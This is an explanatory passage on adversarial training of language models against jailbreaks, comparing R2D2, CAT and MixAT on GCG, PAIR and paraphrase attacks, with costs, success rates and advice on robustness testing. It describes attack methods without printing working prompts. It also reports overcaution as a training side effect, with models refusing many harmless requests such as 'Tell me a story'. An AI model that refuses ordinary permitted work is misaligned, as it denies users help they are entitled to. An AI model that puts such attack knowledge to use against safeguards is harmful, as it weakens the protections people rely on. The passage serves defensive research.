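### Adversarial training on GCG prompts

Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and updating its weights. After each attack, the update makes the affirmative target less likely and a refusal more likely for the attacked prompt. The training also includes ordinary conversations, because a model trained only to refuse would soon refuse everything.

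Adversarial training has to update its attacks as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded after training rose from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr 7B, and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B. An attack that takes a lot of compute is therefore a serious obstacle to this kind of training.

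R2D2, the training method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, used GCG to attack eight prompts in each of 500 training steps. At 20 minutes per prompt, running GCG from scratch every time would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and gave each selected prompt only five more GCG steps, continuing from where it had last stopped. Every 50 training steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

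GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of the requests, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. The protection was weaker against attacks that did not resemble GCG, such as PAIR. The training also had a side effect that standard benchmarks did not detect. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request was phrased as a polite question. The same rewording got it to answer a harmful request. It had apparently learned to refuse requests written in the blunt style of the training examples, whatever their content.

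### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with small changes to the embeddings of the request. For each training example, their method (CAT) takes ten gradient steps and keeps each token's embedding within a fixed distance of its original value. This is close to the attack that Mądry and colleagues used on images. It doesn't mix tokens, and the changed embeddings never have to be turned back into text.

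Training on these changes also protected models against text-based attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a model the same way but without the attacks, it became no more robust, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only four models, which makes it much less impressive.

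R2D2 reportedly needs 299 times as many passes through the model as CAT. That count assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, four times the number that Mazeika and colleagues report. The gap in GPU-hours is far smaller. Dékány and colleagues needed about 13 hours of A100 time to train Zephyr 7B with CAT, roughly a tenth of R2D2's 128. Part of that difference comes from training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

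The two groups disagree about how well CAT works. For Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of the requests with R2D2 and 10% with CAT. Dékány and colleagues tested the published versions of both models and got 7.5% with R2D2 and 42.5% with CAT. Both groups used only 40 requests, but chance can't plausibly explain a reversal this large. Differences in how they ran PAIR or selected the requests may explain it.

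### Combining text and embedding attacks

MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, makes small changes to the embeddings of a request, which is paraphrased half of the time and plain otherwise. Paraphrasing moves the starting point to a different region of the embedding space, and the gradient steps then search nearby. The table gives their results for Zephyr 7B. "Any attack" counts the requests on which at least one of the six attack methods or the plain request succeeded, and the last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

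| Trained on | Cost | GCG | Paraphrases | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | none | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG prompts (R2D2) | $192 | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Perturbed embeddings (CAT) | $20 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrases | $9 | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Perturbed paraphrases (MixAT) | $11 | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
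| MixAT with some GCG prompts | $80 | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Each attack figure comes from 40 requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15% for MixAT under any attack, a difference of one request.) Training on one kind of attack mostly protects against that kind. Combining paraphrases with embedding changes protects against far more, at about a seventeenth of R2D2's cost, but the model then refuses a quarter of harmless requests. Llama 3 8B answered only 40% of harmless requests after training with the same method, down from 98% before.

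These results only partly support the hope that attacks needing little compute would make adversarial training practical. The training did come to need little compute, but mainly because the attacks no longer had to produce real tokens. PGD did not contribute to this change, and none of these methods trains on PGD's relaxed prompts or on the suffixes it produces from them.

PGD could still help with the version in the last row of the table. Only a tenth of its training examples used GCG, with 100 steps each, yet training on one H200 processor took 16 hours instead of about two. If PGD produced equally useful prompts ten times as fast, the extra 14 hours would shrink to 1.4, for a total of about three and a half. Routinely including suffix attacks would then be practical. PGD also attacks many requests at once, which suits training in batches, and a pool like R2D2's could store the relaxed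 prompts so that small changes accumulate across training steps. However, PGD may need hundreds of iterations before the highest-weighted tokens change, and the model's parameters would keep changing in the meantime.

Training directly on the mixtures would avoid that delay because it needs no discretization. It would probably resemble CAT, since both expose the model to inputs that no user can type. It is an open question whether mixtures of real embeddings would protect the model better than CAT's small changes in arbitrary directions.

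### Why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness

R2D2 is the clearest example of the risk of testing with only one kind of attack. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, GCG failed on all 40 requests, while paraphrases succeeded on 65% of them. A tester who ran only GCG would have reported a perfect defence. PGD would be a poor second test here, because it also searches for meaningless suffixes and usually optimizes the same affirmative target.

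A search can also fail while a working suffix exists. Mazeika and colleagues observed that GCG could not reach a low loss on the R2D2 model. That could mean that few effective suffixes remain or that the gradient has become a worse guide to them, and the loss alone can't distinguish the two. Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack. In experiments by Geisler and colleagues, Llama 3 defended with circuit breaking withstood ordinary GCG almost completely but was much more vulnerable to GCG with the REINFORCE objective.

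Even for a single attack, a small test leaves the success rate uncertain. If an attack fails on all of 40 randomly chosen requests, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. With 200 requests, the limit falls to 1.5%. Testing only one reply per prompt can also miss harmful answers that would appear in a service with many users. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand replies will almost certainly not produce one in a single reply, but it has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000 replies.

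A fast attack is still a sensible first step, because one confirmed success shows a weakness. Suppose a 60-second attack succeeds on 110 of the 200 requests in the earlier example. A 600-second attack then needs to run only on the other 90, and the two attacks take 18 GPU-hours in total instead of 33. The tester could use the 15 hours saved for paraphrases and repeated sampling, which are more likely than another suffix search to expose a different weakness.
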